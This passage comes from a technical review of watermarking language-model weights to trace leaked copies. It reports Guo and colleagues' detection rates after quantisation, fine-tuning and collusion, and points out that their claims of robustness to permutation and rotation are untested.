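Guo and colleagues report detecting the mark in all three models they tested. Rounding the weights to four bits left detection at 100 percent, except in the many-recipient version for Gemma-2B, where it fell to 84 percent. After fine-tuning, most of the marked places still ranked among the best 20 percent. Assuming that each place does so independently with a probability of 80 percent, they calculate a detection rate of 99.96 percent and a 0.007 percent chance of naming a wrong recipient among 100,000. Recipients can weaken the mark by averaging their copies, and how many colluders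 it withstands depends on the settings. With one setting for Llama-3-8B, they could still identify up to eight.

They also claim resistance to permutation, scaling and invertible matrices, but their robustness experiments cover only pruning, quantisation, fine-tuning and collusion. Before reading the mark, they restore the order of the stream's coordinates by matching the columns of the embedding matrix. As with AWM, the matching works for a permutation but fails after a full rotation. But the owner has the original embeddings and can use Procrustes alignment to undo the rotation before looking for the mark.
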